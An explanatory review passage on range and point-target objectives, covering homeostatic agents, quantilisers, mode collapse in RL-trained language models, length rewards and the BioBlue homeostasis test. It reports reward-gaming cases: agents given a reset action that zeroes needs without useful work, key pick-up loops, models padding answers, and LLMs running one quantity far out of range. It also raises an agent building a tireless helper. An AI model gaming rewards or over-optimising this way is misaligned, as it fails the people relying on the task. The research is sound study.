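A planner can handle objectives of this kind. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostasis as reducing "drive", the mismatch between an agent's internal state and a stable one. The paper proves that its method can solve both the usual problem and a variant that penalises drive in only one direction.

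Learning agents have had more trouble. Metoyer gave agents three needs: to see new views, pick up a key and open a door. Each need grew over time, and the agents earned reward for reducing them. Over an episode, this reward could not exceed the starting drive of 0.75. The agents also earned a separate reward for completing the task. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero without doing anything useful.

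In the first task, agents with the reset action learned to complete the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. Agents with the reset could have got more reward in the first task, where the best plan used the reset once or twice, still completed the task and got a total of at least 1.46. The trained agents got about 0.7. Their actions stayed close to random, so Metoyer describes this as a failure to learn the task rather than as mastery of the reset. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset fixed the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried penalties. Agents learned the task in all 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and 1 of 20 with no penalty.

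Some agents neglected needs even without a reset action. When needs grew quickly in the first task, many agents spent whole episodes picking up and dropping the key. This kept their need to hold something low but left the other two needs close to their maximum, which the formula penalised heavily. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer switched off a standard adjustment in the learning algorithm, and it didn't persist in the second task. The experiments used small grid worlds and a single algorithm, but they show that an agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when its objective has the right optimum.

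There is also an objection in principle that an agent that avoids effort might build a tireless helper to guard one of its ranges, much as Armstrong's satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. Defenders reply that a helper that uses up resources or causes damage would push other quantities out of range, which would count against the agent. This reply works only for quantities that the formula includes.

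### What the designs do inside the range

None of these designs automatically makes an agent leave things alone. The 1,000 rooms are again an example, with a spread of 2 °C around 20 °C and a range of 16 to 24 °C.

An aspiration-based agent has no preference among outcomes inside the range, so the result depends on how it picks among candidates. If it picks a new temperature for each room at random from the whole range, the spread across rooms rises slightly, to 2.3 °C, but each room's temperature changes by about 2.5 °C on average, so many occupants lose the temperature they had. If the agent instead favours actions close to a default of doing nothing, most rooms can stay as they are.

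A quantiliser's behaviour depends on both its score and its trusted distribution. If people choose temperatures with the same spread of 2 °C, and the score penalises squared distance from 20 °C, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks only temperatures within about 0.25 °C of the target, which reduces the spread to about 0.15 °C. If the score instead records only whether a temperature is in range, and ties are broken at random, the spread is 1.76 °C. The quantiliser will preserve each room's own temperature only if the trusted distribution describes what people do in that room. If they leave a comfortable room alone nine times in ten, the quantiliser does so at least as often.

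A homeostatic agent with an effort penalty behaves like the optimiser in the earlier room calculations. With the squared formula and one shared target, it corrects every room. With the range formula, it leaves 954 rooms untouched. Of the three designs, only this one can do this without a default policy or a record of what people usually do, but it needs the right range for every quantity that matters.

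## Does accepting many answers keep a language model's answers diverse?

A quantiliser limits how far an agent can depart from a trusted distribution of actions. Developers of language models often do something similar by rewarding good answers and penalising the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, the base model. If every acceptable answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the objective is a tolerance range over answers. Training on this objective often leaves the model repeating one or two acceptable answers, although in theory it should remove only the unacceptable ones and preserve the variety among the rest.

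### The ideal result

Let a(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. Training maximises

average reward − b × average of log[p(y)/a(y)]

where both averages are over the trained model's answers and b is the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two models are identical. The best possible result is the tilted distribution:

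p(y) is proportional to a(y) × exp(reward/b)

With yes-or-no rewards, the formula multiplies the probability of every acceptable answer by the same factor, exp(1/b), and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The acceptable answers therefore keep their relative frequencies. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with five possible answers, of which only the first three are acceptable:

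| Penalty b | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 19.9% | 43.7% | 35.8% | 0.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% |

The last row is the filtered model, the distribution you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every unacceptable answer. It is the closest distribution to the base model that contains only acceptable answers.

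The value of b needed to get 90% acceptable answers depends on the base model. It is 0.46 if half of the base model's answers are acceptable, and 0.23 if only a tenth are. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the percentage first and calculating b from it.

A distance reward has a very different ideal result. Suppose the answers are room temperatures, and the base model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. With the reward −(y − 20)², the tilted distribution is a narrower bell curve with variance

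1 / (1/4 + 2/b)

The spread falls from 2 °C to 0.67 °C at b = 1 and to 0.22 °C at b = 0.1, and it approaches zero as the penalty weakens further. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for any temperature from 16 to 24 °C, the spread is 1.85 °C at b = 1 and never falls below 1.76 °C, however small b becomes.

### When the penalty is missing or weak

Without the penalty, the filtered model and a model that always gives the same acceptable answer both score 1. Dymetman proves this, and so do Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Some developers leave the penalty out because they think it is too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. The details of training then determine which of the equally scored models they get.

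A weak penalty can also fail if the model is unable to represent the filtered model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can easily learn a single sequence by heart, but to match the filtered model it has to get the probabilities right at every point where acceptable answers branch. If it can't, it has to settle for something else. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for the five-answer example. Their scores under the training objective are:

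| Candidate | Answers 1, 2 and 3 | Acceptable | Score at b = 0.1 | Score at b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36% | 100% | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Close to the filtered model | 19%, 41%, 33% | 93% | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated on one answer | 5%, 5%, 88% | 98% | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The concentrated candidate scores higher than the varied one when b is below about 0.064. It gains 0.05 from having more acceptable answers, and the penalty for its lost variety shrinks as b falls.

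Dymetman also trained a tiny model on sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was acceptable if its last symbol matched its first, so nine of the 27 possible sequences were acceptable. The model chose the third symbol by looking only at the second, so it could not represent the filtered model. At b = 0.5, the most common sequence, 000, made up 37% of its output. At b = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together made up 97%, and at b = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. In the filtered model, the six acceptable sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 would make up about 49% of the output.

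The model's limitation doesn't fully explain this collapse. Even the restricted model could start and end every sequence with 0 and vary the middle symbol. All its sequences would be acceptable, and it would score higher than a model that only repeats 000 because it would be closer to the base model. The last stage of the collapse must therefore have come from the training procedure, which failed to find this better solution. An unrestricted model also collapsed when Dymetman trained it with a small b from the start. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate b greatly reduced the problem, which suggests developers should lower the penalty gradually.

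### Answers that were rare to begin with

The ideal result preserves the base model's variety but doesn't add to it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing two answers with rewards R₁ and R₂:

log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log[a(y₁)/a(y₂)] + (R₁ − R₂)/b

If two good answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so an answer that is 15 times as common as the other in the base model is still 15 times as common in the ideal result, whatever the value of b.

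When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. At b = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely, if the two were equally likely before training. A reward that grades answers on a fine scale therefore works much like a point target when the penalty is weak.

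GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common training objectives specify a result concentrated on a few answers, so a model can lose diversity even if training works perfectly. This is convincing when acceptable answers earn unequal rewards, but when their rewards are equal, the ideal result is only as concentrated as the base model's distribution over those answers. The objective therefore doesn't explain any further loss of diversity.

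They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With standard penalties, the trained model wrote only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which was the more common answer in the base model. According to the formula, the ratio between the two should have stayed the same. Unless the base model hardly ever wrote 2, the training process must have made the imbalance worse.

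Their remedy gives rarer good answers a slightly higher reward, just enough to cancel the difference in the base model. Let z be the good answer with the highest base probability. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + b × log[a(z)/a(y)]

In the five-answer example with b = 0.1, the rewards for the three good answers become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and the ideal result gives each of these answers a probability of one third. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often.

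The gains were smaller on open-ended chat questions. GX-Chen and colleagues compared their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 with their method, depending on the form of the penalty. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve.

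### Common answers get more reinforcement

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can widen a gap between two equally good answers. A model gives each answer an internal score and turns these scores into probabilities. On average, one update changes an answer's score in proportion to

its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

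The probability appears because the model learns from an answer only when it produces that answer. Suppose there are two good answers and one bad one, and the update uses a step size of 1:

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reward minus average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in score | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.363 | 0.230 | 0.406 |

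Both good answers become more common, but A gains more. The logarithm of the ratio of A to B rises by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the ratio goes from 1.5 to 1.58. Because A is further ahead, it then receives a larger share of later updates.

Sinha and colleagues argue that this feedback makes the ratio grow exponentially, even when the rewards are equal. Their own equation contradicts this for yes-or-no rewards. The reward for a good answer exceeds the average by exactly the share of bad answers, so the logarithm of the ratio grows at the rate

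share of bad answers × (probability of A − probability of B)

As training removes the bad answers, this rate falls towards zero. Solving the equation for the example, with training treated as a continuous process, gives these results:

| Ratio of A to B | Share of bad answers | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 16% | 6 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 43 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 330 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 36,000 |

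If the ratio's logarithm had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.05 per update, the ratio would have reached 100 after 84 updates. In the long run the ratio grows without limit, but only with the square root of the number of updates, so it doubles each time the number of updates quadruples. Equal rewards therefore slow the collapse a great deal but don't prevent it. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, likewise conclude that training of this idealised kind ends with a single winning answer.

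The equation leaves out the penalty for drifting, which counteracts the collapse by pulling the ratio back towards its value in the base model. It also leaves out a step in GRPO that divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step speeds up the collapse because it keeps the updates larger when bad answers are rare. With very large groups, the ratio would grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates, which is much faster but still not exponential.

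Chance also affects which good answers survive training. If GRPO samples 16 answers per question, a good answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6%. When a good answer doesn't appear, any update that favours the other good answers lowers its probability further. Lochab and colleagues simulated training with three good answers that were equally likely at the start. One came to dominate, and chance determined which. This effect also weakens as the model improves, because when all 16 answers in a group are correct, none is above the group's average and there is no update. But a language model uses the same network for every question, so updates from questions it still gets wrong may keep changing its answers to those it already gets right.

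### Dividing by popularity

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. In the example, A's reward becomes 1/0.3 = 3.33 and B's becomes 1/0.2 = 5, and the average reward is 2. The scores now change by

0.3 × (3.33 − 2) = 0.4 for A

0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6 for B

so the rarer answer gains more. The two answers stop diverging once they are equally common.

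When rewards differ, inverse probability scaling makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so many poor answers can together outweigh an excellent one. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones have rewards of 0.1 each, the poor answers make up 10/11, or 91%, of the output. The method therefore suits yes-or-no rewards better than graded ones.

In practice, the algorithm estimates an answer's probability by counting how often it appears in the group, which requires a way to recognise when two answers are the same. If 16 essays are all worded differently, each counts as a separate answer with a frequency of 1/16, and the scaling doesn't change their relative rewards.

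Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles where a computer can list every valid solution. After training a model with 4 billion parameters, they measured the share of valid solutions that it found:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

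The results depended on group size. On the first puzzle, the method found 17.6% of the solutions with groups of four and up to 43.9% with groups of 16, but no more than 35.3% with groups of 32.

Their results for drug discovery are harder to interpret. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while an established algorithm called REINVENT found about one. In an earlier paper, GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and score threshold, and it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 such molecules. The set-ups must have differed in some way, and the baseline in the later paper may have been unusually weak. In the earlier paper, changing the rewards raised the number of molecules found by only about 4%.

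### How much variety trained models lose

To measure lost variety, researchers have to decide when two correct answers are really different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark of problems with many solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning a meal from a limited pantry. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses. Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

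1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. In Dymetman's example it is 64% for the filtered model and 19% for the concentrated candidate.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three algorithms reduced the diversity of its answers in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python programming problems in the test set in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

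Much stronger models also repeat themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. These tests don't show which part of the model's training caused the repetition.

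Repetition does no harm to a user who needs one correct answer, but it matters more if that answer becomes unusable. Lochab and colleagues prove that giving all correct answers the same probability best protects against losing some of them. In the five-answer example, if the most common good answer became unusable, the filtered model would still give a usable answer 56% of the time, compared with 67% for a model with equal shares.

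Users can get some variety back without retraining by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. For GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, mostly because its answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

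### Practising old solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also propose a remedy based on replay. Whenever the model finds a new solution to a training problem, the method stores one example of it. It then regularly trains the model on all the stored examples with equal weight, so a solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one that it found a thousand times. A stored solution can't disappear just because the model has stopped producing it.

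They compared full replay with a version that stored only the first solution to each problem. These are averages over the five kinds of problem for a model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | At least one correct answer in eight | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 44% | 0.4% |
| One stored solution per problem | 71% | 22% |
| Every solution found | 80% | 37% |

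Replaying a single past success produced most of the gain in accuracy and more than half of the gain in diversity. Training for 50% longer without replay did not improve either by much. In tests that removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, models trained with replay were also more likely to have a valid alternative.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model can also preserve variety, but on average it reduced accuracy more than replay did for the same diversity. It did better on the Python and pantry problems, where the base model's answers were already varied. This fits the tilted distribution, in which the penalty can keep only the variety already in the base model. Replay can add solutions that were rare in the base model, but only if the model first generates them and a program can tell them apart.

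### Making the distribution the target

Other methods specify how often the model should give each answer. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate a target share for every answer in a sampled group, proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how strongly the shares favour better answers. In a group with two correct answers and two wrong ones, α = 0.5 gives targets of 44% for each correct answer and 6% for each wrong one. The method combines the usual reward with a penalty on the squared difference between these targets and the model's actual shares. This point target protects variety because it includes variety, as the target for the retrained weather model did.

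Li and colleagues tested the method on hard planning problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Average solution quality was 43.9% with the method and 40.1% with GRPO. On problems that included images, it was 43.1% with the method and 38.4% with GRPO. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%. The better solutions are indirect evidence that the method keeps exploring for longer.

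Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for unequal shares among the correct answers in a group. On one mathematics competition, this raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. It also increased the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%. But in tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, this method and several other alternatives to replay helped on some kinds of problem but not consistently.

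Equal shares aren't always the right target. The base model may give an answer rarely because it is obscure or badly explained, even if it passes the check. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The trained model is compared with this target using a family of measures that range from mainly penalising wrong answers to mainly penalising the omission of correct ones. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, the method covered more of the problems than any earlier method.

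Covering every answer can reduce accuracy if the model can't represent the target. In Dymetman's experiment with three-symbol sequences, the restricted model that best covered the filtered model's answers gave acceptable ones only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. The collapsed model's answers were almost always acceptable, but nearly all of them were 000.

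## How do language models handle exact quantities and ranges?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which often makes them more accurate but can take tens of thousands of tokens and a lot of computing time. Because equally correct answers can differ greatly in length, developers often add a length term to the reward for correctness, with either a point target or an accepted range. Researchers have also asked language models to keep a simulated quantity within a range over many steps, which tests whether a model can follow such an objective without being trained on it.

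### One request, two rewards

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, g the requested length and n the actual length. The first version, L1-Exact, gets the reward

c − α|g − n|

with α = 0.0003, so a miss of 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. The second version, L1-Max, treats the request as an upper limit. Its reward is

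c × clip(α(g − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. If α is the same in both formulas, a correct answer to a request for 2,000 tokens earns:

| Length of the answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |

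L1-Max's reward keeps rising as an answer gets shorter, until the answer is about 1,667 tokens under the limit. With a 2,000-token limit, short answers therefore earn a higher reward than longer ones that are also within the limit.

The formulas also reward extra tokens on hard problems differently. Under the exact reward, going 100 tokens over the requested length lowers the reward by 0.03, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. Below the requested length, extra tokens raise the reward even if they add nothing to the answer. Under the maximum reward, going 100 tokens over the limit cuts the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.47, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 6% of its current value. The required gain is 0.6 percentage points for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 5.7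 points for one it solves 90% of the time. The maximum reward therefore gives L1-Max a stronger incentive to spend extra tokens on hard problems.

L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the request on mathematics, but answers that were too long and too short partly cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, where they don't cancel, was 18%. On subjects outside its training, the average error was 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. Another 500 training steps cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10%, but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck think stricter adherence to the requested length left the model less free to think longer about harder problems.

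Even this much precision seems to require training. *DART* (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, without further training, to shorten its reasoning by set percentages from 10% to 90%, and found that the instruction alone could not reliably produce the requested reductions.

### Accuracy at similar lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck compared both versions with three models that don't reason at length, at roughly the length each of those models normally uses. These are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

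| Comparison model | L1-Exact: tokens | L1-Exact: accuracy | L1-Max: tokens | L1-Max: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 758 | 41.2% | 720 | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 820 | 41.9% | 866 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 859 | 42.2% | 816 | 47.8% |

L1-Max was 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than L1-Exact at similar average lengths. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's shape, because L1-Max was made by training the finished L1-Exact for another 120 steps. The advantage also disappeared in a separate test on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, where L1-Exact scored 12.3% and L1-Max 11.9% with requests of 1,024 tokens.

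With larger budgets, L1-Exact scored about 1% below a version of the same model trained without length control. L1-Max matched that version and often beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens.

### One length for easy and hard problems

Requesting an exact length makes the model's answers equally long even when the problems differ in difficulty. If an easy problem needs 300 tokens and a hard one needs 3,000, requesting 1,000 for both wastes 700 on the first and leaves the second 2,000 short. The user also has to supply the number, as *CODA* (2026) notes in its account of L1, and may not know how hard the problem is.

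*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism of L1-Exact and L1-Max, and instead penalises length more heavily on problems the model finds easy. *e1* (2025) lets the user choose a relative level of effort. At its maximum setting, the model spent about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

A shared upper limit has a similar weakness. *LEAD* (2026) points out that a tight limit forces the model to cut its reasoning short on hard problems, while a loose one rarely affects easy problems.

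There is less evidence about padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a model rewarded for approaching an exact count can fill its budget with repetition, and that the real requirement is one-sided. L1-Exact used some of its extra length productively. Words associated with checking and correcting its work were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. In one example, when asked for 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it added them correctly. But word counts can't show how much of a long answer is useful, and hard mathematics gives a model more to check than an easy question does.

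The harm from cutting answers off is much clearer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped a model at 2,048 tokens when it normally had about 8,000 available. The cap cut off 93.3% of its attempts, and average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason more briefly used about as many tokens as the capped model but stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy. The loss therefore came mainly from interrupting reasoning that was paced for a longer budget.

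### A limit that tightens gradually

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a penalty that is flat over most of the permitted lengths:

- 0 for answers up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − n)/4,096 for lengths n from 16,384 to 20,480
- −1 for anything longer

The system adds a length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns a total of 1 at any length up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 and 0 at 20,480. Unlike L1-Max, this reward does not favour shortening an answer already inside the range.

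Before adding this penalty, the developers found that punishing every cut-off answer gave the model misleading feedback, because some of those answers were sound but unfinished. Leaving all cut-off answers out of the updates raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41%. Each change built on the previous ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

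Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward ignores length. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked easy questions that its model already answered correctly and found that the answers kept growing. When the available window increased from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model filled the larger window instead of saving the space for hard questions.

*DAPO* identifies one factor that can contribute to such growth. The usual form of GRPO, the training algorithm that compares answers within a group, averages the training loss over the tokens in each answer. If two wrong answers have the same reward, each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the correction given to each token in a 1,000-token answer. This makes repetition in long answers harder to remove, even though the reward doesn't favour length.

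### Different ways to set a range

*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) uses a length reward that is 1 between two thresholds and 0 outside them. Like other yes-or-no rewards, it gives little guidance when answers are far outside the range. If every answer in a GRPO group is too long, they all get the same length reward, so it doesn't push the model towards the shorter ones.

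The same paper applies a tolerance to the answers themselves. Text must match exactly after some tidying, while a number read from a chart counts as correct if its relative error is within a set limit. With a 5% limit, for example, any answer from 190 to 210 would pass when the true value is 200. This allows for imprecise readings, but it works less well for quantities such as years, because 2020 would pass when the correct year is 2000.

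*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to imitate human users. It sets a range for the ratio of the model's reply length to the real person's, and replies within that range get no length penalty. Outside the range, the penalty rises linearly up to a cap, with a heavier weight on replies that are too short. Because each example has its own reference length, the range can preserve the difference between a one-line reply and a long one.

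When no reference answer exists, the model's own answers can provide one. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) imposes no penalty up to the median length of the correct answers to the same problem. Above that, the penalty is proportional to the excess and falls mainly on the reasoning steps that contributed least. If the median is 800 tokens, an answer of 1,200 gets a penalty of half the chosen weight. Hard problems automatically get a higher limit. But the limit can also fall during training, because some correct answers usually exceed the median, and shortening them can lower the next median.

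*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that compares each correct answer's length with the mean and standard deviation for that problem. It also adapts to difficulty, but its penalty isn't constant over any range of lengths, so it always favours shorter answers.

*LACONIC* (2026) instead controls average length. It adjusts the penalty on each token during training until the average settles near a budget. This worked for budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. As with the average room temperature, individual values can differ, so a model averaging 1,650 tokens could use 300 on the easy problem above and 3,000 on the hard one.

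### A range to hold for 100 steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity at a healthy level (a homeostatic objective) without being trained on the task. At each step, the model chose how many units to consume, which raised the level by that amount. The level then changed by a random amount from −5 to 3, so it fell by 1 per step on average if the model consumed nothing. Each model had 10 runs of 100 steps, with access to its full history of actions and rewards.

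The model got a reward of 1 for each unit consumed. There was no penalty while the level stayed within 10 of the target. Beyond that, the model lost 10 times the distance from the target, whether the level was too high or too low. The penalty therefore jumped from 0 at an error of 10 to 110 at an error of 11.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity. They corrected shortages and waited when the level was too high. The trouble came in a second version with two independent quantities, each with its own target of 100 and range of 90 to 110. The models often managed both for a while, then pushed one far beyond its range. These steps come from one GPT-4o mini run:

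| Step | Units of B consumed | B's distance above target | A's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | −2 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 6 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 | 6 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 2 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | −6 |

From step 31, consumption of B usually rose by 5 units at a time. A stayed within its range throughout, so the model had not simply become incoherent. In another run, it managed both quantities for about 40 steps before B began to climb, ending 227 above its target. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once this started.

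The reward for consumption means that the objective wasn't flat inside the range, but this reward can't outweigh the penalty for the runaway. Finishing a run at the top of the range instead of the centre allows only 10 extra units of consumption in total. At step 99, the model gained 325 for consuming B and lost 109,840 for B's level. However, the model received these rewards separately, without a total, so it had to weigh them itself.

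The problem isn't specific to ranges, because the same models also neglected one of two objectives in a task that had no range. They could harvest up to 10 units per step from two resources, A and B, and each extra unit of a resource earned less as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested only A for the last 90 steps. At the final step this earned about 0.9, while harvesting B would have earned about 6.3. A hint to balance the two improved performance but didn't prevent every failure. *BioBlue* has no version with an exact target, so it can't show whether these models handle exact targets or ranges better.

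Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They read the logs, labelled recurring patterns and published selected examples, partly because averages would hide failures that began at different steps or affected different quantities. That is a good reason to read individual runs, but counting failed runs would also have avoided the problem. Random changes can push a level above its range through no fault of the model, which can't consume a negative amount. The long, accelerating runs are much clearer failures than a brief departure from the range.

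One proposed explanation is that the models copied the pattern of their recent actions instead of responding to the current level. The steady increases of 5 fit this explanation. A later abstract of *BioBlue* presents it as a hypothesis, but does not explain why the runaways occur only with more than one objective.

Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes counting failures automatically and testing more models. One planned test shows the model only the latest state, which is enough to choose a good action. If the runaways disappeared when the model couldn't see the history, that would support the copying explanation.
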